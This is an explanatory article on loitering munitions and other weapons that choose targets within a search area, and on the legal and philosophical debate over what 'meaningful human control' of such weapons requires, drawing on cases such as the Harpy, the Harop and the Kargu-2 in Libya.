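# What meaningful human control requires for weapons that choose targets within a search area

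## How does a weapon search an area and choose a target?

The user of a search-area weapon sets an area to search but does not choose an individual target before launch. The weapon travels to the area, searches for objects that match a stored description, and strikes one. The best-known example is the Harpy, a drone with a built-in warhead that attacks radars. Israel developed it in the 1980s and 1990s and has sold versions to China, India, South Korea and Turkey, according to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023). Other manufacturers have since designed comparable weapons for use against tanks and ships.

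Armed forces want these weapons because many targets move or hide. A commander may know that an enemy air defence unit has radars somewhere in a district without knowing where they will be on a given night. A weapon that can search the district could still find and attack them, but at launch nobody knows which object it will hit, or exactly where and when. Since 2013 governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued over what people must still control in such an attack, usually under the phrase "meaningful human control".

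Search-area weapons are a type of autonomous weapon system. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, defines these systems as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention after a person activates them. The definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, so a weapon with a very simple sensor can qualify. Not everyone accepts this definition, and Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed the lack of any agreed meaning for the term.

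### One mission from planning to impact

The Harpy is a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that circles or searches before it dives on a target. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it "fully autonomous" in its sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) and advertises on its website that a user can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location.

Before launch, the user sets where the munition may attack, how long it may search and what it may hit. The user enters the area as GPS coordinates or a pre-programmed route. Fuel limits the search to about nine hours, according to the manufacturer's figures that Bode and Watts cite. A target profile defines what the munition may hit. It is a stored description that an object must match before the munition strikes it, and it can describe a shape, heat pattern, movement or radio signal. The Harpy's profile consists of the frequency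 bands in which enemy radars transmit.

A crew then launches the munition from a canister on land or on a ship. A later upgrade added a data link that lets an operator designate targets, but the munition can work without it, in which case the launch is the last human action. This point is called activation. After it, a weapon needs no further human action to select and strike a target, so people must make every judgement about the strike beforehand.

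The munition flies to its area and switches on its seeker, a receiver that picks up radar emissions. It then searches the area for emitting radars and can rank what it finds using pre-programmed rules, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). For instance, it might look first for the radar of a long-range missile battery and move on to secondary targets only if no such radar is transmitting.

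When a signal falls within the stored bands, the munition turns toward the source and dives into it. If the radar stops transmitting during the approach, the munition can break off and resume its search pattern. SIPRI found that loitering munitions usually self-destruct if they find no target, although some larger models can fly back to base.

The user of a Harpy therefore chooses a category of target, an area and a period of time. Which radar the munition hits depends on which crews are transmitting as it passes. It could hit a false match, which is a person or object that fits the profile but is unlawful to attack, such as a civilian radar operating in one of the listed bands.

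### Who picks the target

People use words such as "autonomous", "loitering" and "fire and forget" for three designs that differ in who or what picks the individual target, and how. Much of the confusion in public debate comes from treating these designs as one.

With some munitions, the operator picks the target on video. IAI's Harop, a later product than the Harpy, carries a camera instead of the Harpy's radar receiver. It flies itself to a holding area and circles there. The operator directs it toward the target area, studies the video, selects an object and orders the attack. The munition then tracks the object and dives, though the operator can abort the dive and try again. FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* reports that a satellite link lets the operator select targets throughout the flight. IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) calls this a "man-in-the-loop" attack. A human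 is usually said to be "in the loop" if the weapon waits for a person's decision on each target, "on the loop" if a person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if neither is true.

A person picks a homing munition's target before launch, by radar, sonar or eyesight, and the munition only steers itself onto that target, without needing video. The Washington think tank CNAS (2015) traces this design to the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War. A submarine crew found a ship and fired at it. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, switched on two underwater microphones and steered toward the noise of the ship's propeller. The American HARM missile similarly steers toward the emissions of a radar that its user has already found.

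With the Harpy, the munition picks the target. Only this design makes a search-area weapon.

The HARM and the Harpy both follow radar emissions to their source, and neither needs guidance after launch. They differ in how far and how long they can fly, and the Harpy's sensor need not be more sophisticated. According to CNAS, a HARM flies at most 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres per hour, which keeps it in the air for about four and a half minutes. A Harpy can cover 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres per hour, so it can stay up for at least 2.7 hours, about 36 times as long. Because a HARM's flight is so short, someone who fired one at no particular radar would very probably waste it, so the user has to know the target before launch.

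The boundary therefore depends on how people use a weapon as well as on how engineers build it. Some air-to-air missiles fly to a point in the sky before they switch on their seekers, which then accept any aircraft that fits the stored parameters. Pilots still choose the target by firing so that only the aircraft they mean to hit will be in the seeker's field of view. With a wide enough field of view or a long enough search, the pilot would no longer be choosing the aircraft.

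Several weapons can also change how they choose targets from one mission to the next. Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles on its own, or follow a laser that an operator points at a chosen target. The Mini Harpy combines a radar receiver with a camera, and IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement" of fixed and moving targets. IAI's website offers man-in-the-loop or fully autonomous operation "as an option". The Harop's classification is also less clear than its brochure suggests, since SIPRI listed it in 2017 among four operational munitions that could complete an attack alone. Whether a mission involves a search-area weapon therefore depends on the mode used, which outsiders usually cannot check.

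### Sensor-fused munitions and mines

Two other kinds of weapon also strike without a person choosing the individual object. One is the sensor-fused munition, which releases several smaller charges over a group of vehicles, such as a column of tanks. Each charge uses its own sensor to find a vehicle and home in on it. The user chooses the group, but not which vehicles the charges will hit.

CNAS grouped this weapon with homing munitions because its flight is very short, it cannot search an area several kilometres across, and a user who did not know of a specific group of tanks would waste it. The ICRC counts it as an autonomous weapon. They disagree about what "target" means. For CNAS it can mean a group of vehicles, while the ICRC asks whether the user knows the specific person or object that will trigger the strike. The ICRC's reading fits the legal question better, because the law protects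 an ambulance driving in a column of tanks whatever the user knew about the column as a whole.

A mine, by contrast, stays where someone laid it and the target comes to it, so the user knows where it is but not who will set it off, or in which year. When aircraft or artillery scatter mines, the user knows only the boundaries of the minefield. The ICRC treats mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and the harm they did led states to write separate treaties about them. Mines do not search, so they are not search-area weapons. The encapsulated torpedo mine comes closer, because when a ship passes, it opens a capsule and releases a torpedo that tracks the ship. Russia and China had one, the PMK-2, in service in 2015, and CNAS thought it arguably closer to a loitering munition than to an ordinary mine.

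| Weapon | Reach of its search | Time it stays active | What the user knows at activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The seeker's view around one radar | About 4.5 minutes | The individual radar |
| Sensor-fused munition | The ground around one group of vehicles | Very short | The group, but not which vehicles |
| Harpy | A wide area | Hours | The class of target and the area |
| Encapsulated torpedo mine | The waters around the mine | Until a ship triggers it | The mine's position and the class of target |
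| Land mine | None | Until someone triggers or clears it | The mine's position or the minefield |

### Rule-based and learned profiles

The software in any of these weapons must test whether a sensor reading fits the target profile. Engineers can build this test in two ways, which fail differently.

In a rule-based target profile, people write the test explicitly. The Harpy, for example, tests whether a signal lies in one of its listed frequency bands. The same signal gets the same result every time, even when that result is wrong. A civilian radar or a decoy transmitter on an empty hillside will pass every time if it transmits in a listed band, and an enemy radar that moves to an unlisted band will escape, even if it looks military to a human observer. These errors occur because the rule does not exactly match the intended targets. Because the rule is explicit, a planner can look for them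 before launch by checking what else in the area transmits on those frequencies, though the planner's information may be incomplete.

A weapon's targeting rules can be more elaborate than a list of frequencies. Operators of Norway's Naval Strike Missile use photographs of ships to build a library of silhouettes and three-dimensional heat models, and the missile compares what its infrared seeker detects with this library. Its maker, Kongsberg, says the probability of an accidental attack on a civilian ship is close to zero, but SIPRI, which reports the claim, gives no test results to support it.

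Engineers train a learned profile on examples instead of writing its test by hand. They collect a large set of labelled images, some showing tanks and some not, and a training procedure adjusts the weights of a neural network until its outputs match the labels. The finished classifier takes a new image and returns a score, for example 0.93 for "tank". The weapon strikes if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of tractors hit by mistake but lets more real tanks escape.

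A classifier of this sort tends to fail where the world differs from its training images. Bode and Watts describe the concern that dependence on data makes weapons "brittle", so that they work reliably only in surroundings like those they were trained on. Snow or a camouflage net might lower the score of a real tank, while a lorry loaded with pipes might score high. An engineer who inspected the weights afterwards might not be able to explain why. The planner has no list of frequencies to check here, but can have an error rate from tests on many images. That rate holds only as far as the test images resemble the search area on the day.

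The problem is worse if the network keeps learning after launch, because the system that carries out the attack is then different from the one the testers examined. The ICRC argues that such a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful in every setting, because its user cannot foresee what it will strike. A classifier that engineers freeze before launch does not change after testing, but it can be just as hard to explain.

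Learned target profiles were rare in fielded loitering munitions a few years ago. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 models in 2023 and found references to AI in only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. The ICRC now lists the rapid integration of AI into targeting among the main trends in military investment.

Both kinds of profile describe physical properties, not legal status. For example, a tank has the same shape whether its crew is firing or climbing out to surrender.

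### The law and the forum

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a conflict may fight. It also applies to new technology. Its duties apply to people, so commanders and soldiers must judge whether the attacks they plan and carry out are lawful.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main rules on targeting. Its Article 36 requires states to review new weapons. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, though they accept some of its rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

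Three of these rules matter most for search-area weapons. Distinction means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule on precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to verify targets, choose means that spare civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

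Distinction also depends on the kind of object. A tank, a warship or a military radar is a military objective by nature. A farmhouse becomes one only through its location, purpose or use, for instance when soldiers move in, and it can lose that status when they leave. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against military objectives by nature, and mostly where there are no civilians.

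Lawyers disagree about whether the rules require a human to make these judgements. The ICRC says they do, and that nobody may delegate the judgements to a machine process. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the rules on precautions require an analysis but do not say that a human must perform it. On that view, a machine would satisfy the law if it performed the analysis as well as a person does.

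States have discussed the question mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a text. From 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts discussed what the CCW calls lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) and reported to the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026.

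### Four cases

The arguments about control come out differently depending on the target and the surroundings. Four hypothetical missions cover most of the range.

In Case A, an anti-radar munition flies over open sea and searches for the radars of enemy warships. Its target profile is a list of frequency bands. The targets are military objectives by nature, and few civilians are nearby. But merchant ships do pass, and they carry navigation radars, so the planner has to make sure the listed bands exclude those radars.

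Case B is an anti-tank munition over a front line that civilians have evacuated. The target profile now describes a vehicle, using its radar image or a learned classifier. Tanks are also military objectives by nature. The most likely false matches are an armoured ambulance or the heavy machinery of a farmer who has come back.

In Case C the same munition, with the same profile, searches a box of 10 by 10 kilometres that civilian buses, lorries and tractors cross throughout the search. The Brimstone's radar can reportedly tell buses and cars from armoured vehicles, and such a capability matters far more here than over the evacuated front line. Because the weapon is identical in Cases B and C, any difference in the verdict must come from where the user sends it.

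Case D is an anti-personnel munition over a town. Its profile has to pick out people, perhaps by body heat, movement or the outline of a rifle. The robotic sentry guns that South Korea developed for its northern border recognise people mainly by heat and motion. SIPRI found that they could not tell a civilian from a soldier, although one model could reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender. In a town, soldiers, residents and medics share the same streets, and a soldier who is wounded or surrenders becomes protected at that moment, possibly long after launch. The ICRC considers the use of autonomous weapons against people difficult, if not impossible, to reconcile with the principle of distinction.

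## What does "meaningful human control" mean?

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of an argument about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier the Ministry of Defence had published a doctrine note that was hard to reconcile with that promise. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and thought this would be legal if the control system assessed distinction and proportionality properly.

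Article 36, a British NGO named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, noticed the gap between the two statements. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a government could promise "human control" and still field a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself. The NGO therefore asked Britain to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three requirements. The people who plan an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the objective, the weapon's effects and the reason for attacking any specific object. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

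Other people soon shortened "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that the shorter phrase could refer to control over the weapon, over its functions of selecting and attacking targets, or over each attack. The difference matters for the Harpy because its user directs the weapon but does not choose which radar it hits.

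### The four conditions of 2016

Heather Roff, then at Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed the idea further in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing for delegates to the UN talks. They start from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding why, is not in control in any substantive sense. They then set out four conditions that increase control.

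The first is predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The weapon should respond as its users expect, fail rarely and fail safely, and work in a way that ordinary users can understand. A weapon that identifies targets from a list of radar frequencies is easier to understand than one that uses a neural network.

Users also need accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon, and the place where it will operate. In a companion paper, Article 36 (2016) adds that users must know which objects the weapon will treat as targets, including objects they do not mean to hit.

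The third condition is timely human action, with a potential for timely intervention. Someone must activate the weapon while the information behind the decision still holds. After that, Roff and Moyes allow "another system, process, or human" to intervene, and they say that "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, so even an automatic self-destruct timer might meet the requirement for intervention.

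Finally, meaningful human control requires accountability. People should know before an attack that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do. Accountability also extends to the organisations that build and maintain the weapon.

All four elements are matters of degree, and Roff and Moyes accept that deciding how much is enough is a political choice. A Harpy on a nine-hour search does well on predictable technology but less well on information about the area, and Roff and Moyes give no formula for weighing one against the other.

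### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a philosophical account from Delft, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to explain the purpose of these conditions using a theory from the literature on free will. According to this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it is their own and responds to reasons. Someone kept indoors by a phobia may see that a stranger outside needs help, but their behaviour does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which a commander acts, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

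They call one of these conditions tracking. The weapon's behaviour must follow the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and the facts on which those reasons depend, and it would have to do so even if the facts were different. They illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It made no errors, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

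A target profile can go wrong in the same way. In Case A, the anti-radar munition over open sea tracks the commander's reasons only as long as no merchant ship transmits in the listed bands. Tracking therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the seeker. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under control if planners gave it a separate lane.

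The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the weapon must understand what it can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for what it does. That person need not be acting at the moment of the strike. A drunk driver may be incapable of control when they crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. Similarly, a launch decision made hours before impact can meet the condition.

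However, the same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition, and there is a responsibility gap even though everyone meant well.

A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may therefore be in full meaningful control of it. Although control makes the crime attributable to someone, it does not make the attack lawful, so a rule requiring control could never replace the rules on targeting.

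### Control and accountability

Much of the demand for control comes from fear of a gap in responsibility. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) describe a weapon that malfunctions and strikes the wrong target, with no one held responsible because the user never chose that target. Roff and Moyes answer that the law already connects responsibility with control. Commanders are liable for crimes they negligently failed to prevent or punish only if they had "effective control" over the people who committed them. If lawyers treat the weapon as a tool rather than an agent, they can look for the person who controlled it. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) adds that it is fair to hold users responsible for a weapon's effects only if they had meaningful control over those effects.

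The American lawyer Rebecca Crootof doubts that control closes the gap. Suppose the commander in Case A checks the frequency bands, studies the shipping and launches a well-tested munition, which then hits a merchant ship because its owner has just fitted an unusual radar. Everyone knows who launched it, but Crootof (2016) argues in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* that international criminal law punishes such violations only when someone acted wilfully, and nobody did here. She would add a regime of "war torts" to deter serious violations and compensate their victims. Critics of strict liability reply that compensation cannot replace punishment, because a criminal conviction also declares that an act was wrong.

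Crootof's point holds for criminal liability. Control is still useful when no crime has taken place, because it gives investigators the identifiable decision they need to start from. They can find out who was supposed to check the bands and whether that person did, and the armed force can then correct or discipline them.

### Approve each target, or set limits beforehand?

The deepest disagreement is over how much a single human decision may cover. On one view, an operator must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens, which the philosopher Peter Asaro calls a "near-time decision". The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed similar minimum conditions in 2014. A commander would need full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to changes since the planning stage, time to think about the target and the likely side effects, and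 a rapid way to suspend or abort the attack. A search-area weapon working alone cannot meet these conditions in any setting.

The structure of the law supports this view. Article 36 notes that the duty of precaution falls on people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and that they must judge a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. Someone who approves a target minutes before impact can judge the object as it is then, while a planner has to predict what the weapon will find.

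The other view is that a person can control an attack by fixing the target profile, area and time in advance. Horowitz and Scharre object that the 2014 conditions describe a kind of control that has rarely existed in war. Soldiers have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since the invention of the catapult, and they could not recall a stone after launching it. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors, and a computer then guides the missile.

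Horowitz and Scharre therefore propose a more modest test. Users must make informed, conscious decisions. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful, and testing and training must give them effective control over the weapon's use. This test requires neither approval of each target nor a way to abort. The military lawyer Mark Roorda similarly thinks that NATO's targeting procedures are enough if commanders follow them properly before launch. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a US Air University paper, Cook proposes judging a weapon by time, geography and discernment.

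The catapult is a good argument against requiring a means of recall for every weapon, but a weaker one for the Harpy. A catapult's crew could not recall the stone, but they had chosen the wall it was aimed at. The user of a Harpy without a data link gives up both recall and the choice of target. Horowitz and Scharre's test requires enough knowledge of "the target" but does not settle the hard question of whether knowing the target's class is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not be close in time or space, but they doubt that following a procedure guarantees that a commander really understands the weapon.

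Article 36, which coined the phrase "meaningful human control", does not require a human to approve every target. It accepts that the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target", in words it takes from the ICRC, and treats limits on target types, duration and area as parts of meaningful control. It has also accepted since 2013 that one attack may include several target objects, but is concerned about how far an attack can extend.

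Article 36 gives the example of a group of fighting vehicles. If they are in a bounded area that the commander knows well, one legal judgement might reasonably cover them all. The more widely they are scattered, the less the commander knows about what surrounds each of them, and at some point a single judgement is no longer reasonable. For places of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer search always mean less control, though a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land. Neither Article 36 nor the law specifies where the limit lies.

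Roff and Moyes set two limits on how much a single human decision can cover. They place the duty of control at the tactical level, so a general's approval of a whole campaign does not satisfy it. They also forbid a weapon to move from one attack to the next without a human order. A single Harpy cannot break the second rule, because it destroys itself in its first strike. Twenty Harpies over different parts of a sea are harder to classify, because the commander may have made one decision where the law requires twenty.

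Each answer gives a different result for Case A. If a person must approve each target, a munition without a data link fails the test even if the nearest merchant ship is hundreds of kilometres away. With a link, an operator could examine each radar contact and approve or refuse the strike, but the link would have to work throughout the search.

If limits set in advance are enough, Case A can meet the standard for meaningful human control. Besides checking the frequency bands, the planner draws the search area away from shipping lanes and keeps the search short enough for the shipping information to stay valid. A merchant ship at 15 knots covers about 250 kilometres in nine hours, so a vessel far outside the area at launch may enter it before a full-length search ends. Under Article 36's version, the commander would probably also need a particular objective, such as a flotilla that intelligence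 reports place in the area, because an order to hit any warship that turns up would be difficult to call a single attack.

### Letting the required control vary

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini think both sides are wrong to look for one rule for every weapon. A strict rule would ban the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles, even though few people object to those guns. A loose rule would let a munition circle for hours over a place that civilians have entered since launch.

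They begin with the jobs that a human has to do. A person must catch errors that the machine's own safeguards miss, must be someone to whom the law can attach responsibility, and must be the moral agent who decides about other people's lives. Amoroso and Tamburrini then adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program proposes several targets and a person chooses among them.
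3. A program selects a target, but cannot attack until a person approves.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a supervisor can overrule it.
5. A program selects and attacks within a mission that people defined beforehand.

If-then rules set the level of human control for each mission, depending on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming missiles and operates in a well-structured setting, level 4 is enough. Levels 1 and 2 are the default for everything else, and states would have to agree on each exception. Loitering and learned decision-making are reasons to keep the default.

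The scheme is flexible mainly about defensive weapons. In Case A the open sea counts as a structured setting, but warships have crews, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow level 3 so that a person can check for people who are out of the fight. A Harpy searching alone operates at level 5, which they reject unless the area and time are so limited that the user really chooses the target, as with a salvo fired at a line of tanks the user has already identified. A nine-hour search would not qualify. They therefore reach the same answer in Case A as the strict view, and governments that already own search-area weapons have little reason to accept the default.

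### Four rival phrases

Governments have argued for years over which words to put in an agreement. The choice between "judgement" and "control" matters more than the choice of an adjective such as "meaningful". A person can finish exercising judgement before launch, even if they can do nothing afterwards. Control also requires that what happens depends on the person, through limits set in advance or a power to intervene.

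"Meaningful human control" suggests that every attack requires some minimum of human control, but interpretations differ widely. Crootof shows that one state could take it to mean that a human must approve each action, another that a human must be able to veto it, and a third only that a human originally programmed the weapon.

"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" keeps both nouns and lets the amount required vary with the setting. Little might be necessary after launch in Case A and a great deal in Case C, where civilian traffic crosses the search box. Its supporters apply the phrase to a weapon's whole life, including design. A state could therefore count engineers' decisions in place of the user's, and Article 36 insists that control matters most at the point of use. According to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, Britain has used the variant "context-appropriate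 human involvement", which is looser because a person can be involved in an attack without controlling it.

US policy refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than control. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that the appropriate level varies with the system, the mission and even the particular function within a weapon. A defensive system against drones may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a city. The phrase is therefore more permissive in some cases than in others, but the armed force that uses the weapon decides what is appropriate.

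In March 2026, American delegates proposed replacing "control" with "good faith human judgement and care". This wording shifts attention to the user's honesty and effort, and requires nothing of the weapon. "Care" recalls the treaty duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Because of that word, a commander who never looked at the shipping data could fail the standard, though one who looked and honestly misread the data might meet it.

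None of these phrases is enough on its own to decide a case, and the ordinary targeting rules apply whichever one is used. On their most natural readings, the phrases would have roughly the following implications for a munition that searches without an operator.

| Phrase | What a person must supply | Case A: open sea | Case C: civilian traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Real influence over each attack | Permitted within tight limits, unless each target needs approval | Barred unless the search is far smaller or an operator approves targets |
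| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Influence that grows with the risk | Permitted | Probably barred |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | An informed decision, at a level the armed force sets | Permitted | Depends on the commander's assessment |
| Good faith human judgement and care | An honest decision and an effort to spare civilians | Permitted | Permitted if the commander honestly and carefully expects a lawful result |

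The United States has two main objections to a fixed standard of control, according to the Lieber Institute. It argues that no single threshold suits every weapon and mission, and that too much attention to technical control over machines can obscure the responsibility of commanders. The first objection is strong against a rule that requires approval of every target, but much weaker against "context-appropriate" control, which is meant to vary with the weapon and mission. The second can also support a requirement for control, because a commander who has judgement without control must answer for events that he or she could not influence.

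### Too vague, or redundant?

Horowitz and Scharre warned early on that the phrase could become "an empty platitude" that seems to settle the problem while everyone means something different by it. Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague. Whichever adjective states choose, they still have to define what control consists of, and "meaningful" is a placeholder for that definition.

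Crootof goes further and counts the term's vagueness as a strength. States agreed that everyone has a right to life before settling what that right implies for abortion or capital punishment. Weapons law already contains open terms, such as the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. That ban settled the extreme cases but left those in between open to argument. Campaigners argued that it covered anti-personnel mines, and the United States answered that self-deactivating mines were not inherently unlawful.

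The mine example also shows the drawback of leaving a term open, since most states ended that argument only by writing a separate treaty. If states leave "meaningful human control" undefined, the armed forces that field the weapons will in effect define it through practice. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, finds that decades of using air defence systems, whose operators may have only seconds to decide, have already shaped what governments regard as enough control.

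A more serious objection is that the requirement is redundant, since a weapon that people can use within the existing rules on targeting might need no further test. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two replies. Some supporters see meaningful human control only as a way to ensure that users can comply with the law. Others want a separate rule that would make a weapon without such control unlawful even if it satisfied every existing rule. Horowitz and Scharre ask this second group what problem the existing rules leave unsolved. Possible answers include accountability, moral responsibility, and the risk that a weapon that is lawful when it works could strike many wrong targets when it fails.

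Article 36 has a better answer for search-area weapons, which is to require control over each attack. The existing rules apply to each "attack" but don't limit how large an attack may be. A box of 100 by 100 kilometres is a hundred times the size of the box in Case C, yet a commander could call the search of either one a single attack and make a single judgement about it. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this, and a national weapons review might miss it because the reviewers would be using the same broad definition of "attack". Requiring control over each attack gives lawyers a reason to refuse the larger box when the commander knows too little about what is inside.

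Crootof accepts that control can add to the law, but she thinks states should reject any interpretation that increases control but puts soldiers and civilians in greater danger. A commander who sends a crewed bomber instead of a precise autonomous munition may keep a person closer to the decision but kill more bystanders. This argument depends on the autonomous weapon being more accurate, which is plausible for a radar-seeking munition over an empty sea but would have to be demonstrated for a vehicle-seeking munition among buses and tractors.

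## What do the weapons already in use leave to humans?

Applying a standard of human control requires knowing whether a person or the weapon picked the target. This is hard to establish for weapons in service because armed forces seldom publish which mode they used. Much of what the public knows comes from manufacturers' advertising or, after a strike, from wreckage that one of the warring sides has examined.

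### A catalogue of 24 munitions

In a 2023 study, Bode and Watts asked whether decades of adding sensors and automation to weapons had changed how much human control people regard as acceptable. They used open sources to catalogue the automated and autonomous functions of 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states have acquired. Some come from countries that have long developed such weapons, including Israel, China and the United States, and others from Australia, Poland and Taiwan. Bode and Watts also did case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

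Bode and Watts report in a summary of the study that 14 of the 24 munitions have target profiles for people and that manufacturers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. At least eight must therefore fall into both groups. The anti-personnel models can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have a range of 5 to 50 kilometres. A circle with a 5-kilometre radius covers about 79 square kilometres, slightly less than the search box in Case C, which civilian traffic crosses. A circle with a 50-kilometre radius covers about 7,850 square kilometres. These are outer limits, since a user can confine the search to a much smaller area.

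Most manufacturers of loitering munitions advertise a human in the loop. They usually describe software that designates a target and an operator who authorises the strike. The operator watches over a two-way data link and can call off the strike if the situation changes. Bode and Watts therefore concluded in 2023 that armed forces did not appear to be using loitering munitions as autonomous weapons. They found it unclear whether anyone had used even the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

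One concern is that some munitions seem to have a latent ability to strike without a human assessment, whatever their makers promise in sales material. The chief executive of AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade munitions, said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission more or less existed already. An armed force that has such a mode may switch it on when it is losing. Even with the mode off, operators may trust the software's suggestions too readily or see too little of the scene to question them.

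The catalogue depends heavily on a small number of sources, many of them connected to the manufacturers. A company may exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to win a sale and play it down after an accusation, so the catalogue can overstate or understate autonomy. The 24 models are a selection that includes several well known from recent wars, so 14 out of 24 is not an estimate for all loitering munitions. Advertising a weapon for use in towns also doesn't show that it has been used there. Bode and Watts wrote the study in collaboration with Article 36 and favour a binding treaty, which matters more for their interpretation than for the counts.

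Since 2023 the larger problem has been that some new weapons have no published marketing material. By 2026 investigators in Ukraine were finding general-purpose computers, which cost a few hundred dollars each, in the wreckage of simple Russian attack drones. A survey of manufacturers' claims would probably miss a weapon assembled this way.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known allegation of autonomous attack concerns the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 a UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it a year earlier to attack militias. Bode and Watts write that the Panel appeared to describe the munition as a lethal autonomous weapon that had attacked without human supervision or intervention.

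STM replied that the operator fully performs the Kargu-2's missions, under the "Man-in-the-Loop principle". But before the Panel's report, the company had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and said that the munition used deep learning, the kind of neural-network training that produces a learned target profile.

The old advertising supports the claim that the Kargu-2 could attack by itself, but it does not show that the crews in Libya used the autonomous mode. Wreckage can identify the model, but the mode is a setting that investigators would normally need mission data or the crew's testimony to establish. STM's denial does not settle the question either, because a manufacturer can describe how its product is supposed to work without knowing how a customer used it. An autonomous attack in Libya is therefore possible but unproven.

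### The Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh

Azerbaijan used Israeli Harops against Armenian forces in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and commentators often mention these strikes alongside Libya. The evidence that the weapons chose their own targets is weaker than in the Libyan case. In the attack mode that IAI advertises, an operator chooses the target, and that mode could explain the strikes.

In 2017, SIPRI listed the Harop as able to attack on its own. That leaves some doubt about whether operators chose the targets, but it does not show how Azerbaijani crews used the weapon three years later. Footage from a munition's camera would show that the video link was working, but not whether the operator searched the scene or merely accepted an object that the software had marked. The strikes are good evidence that loitering munitions matter in war, but they do little to show that the munitions choose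 their own targets.

### The Ukrainian test of 2024

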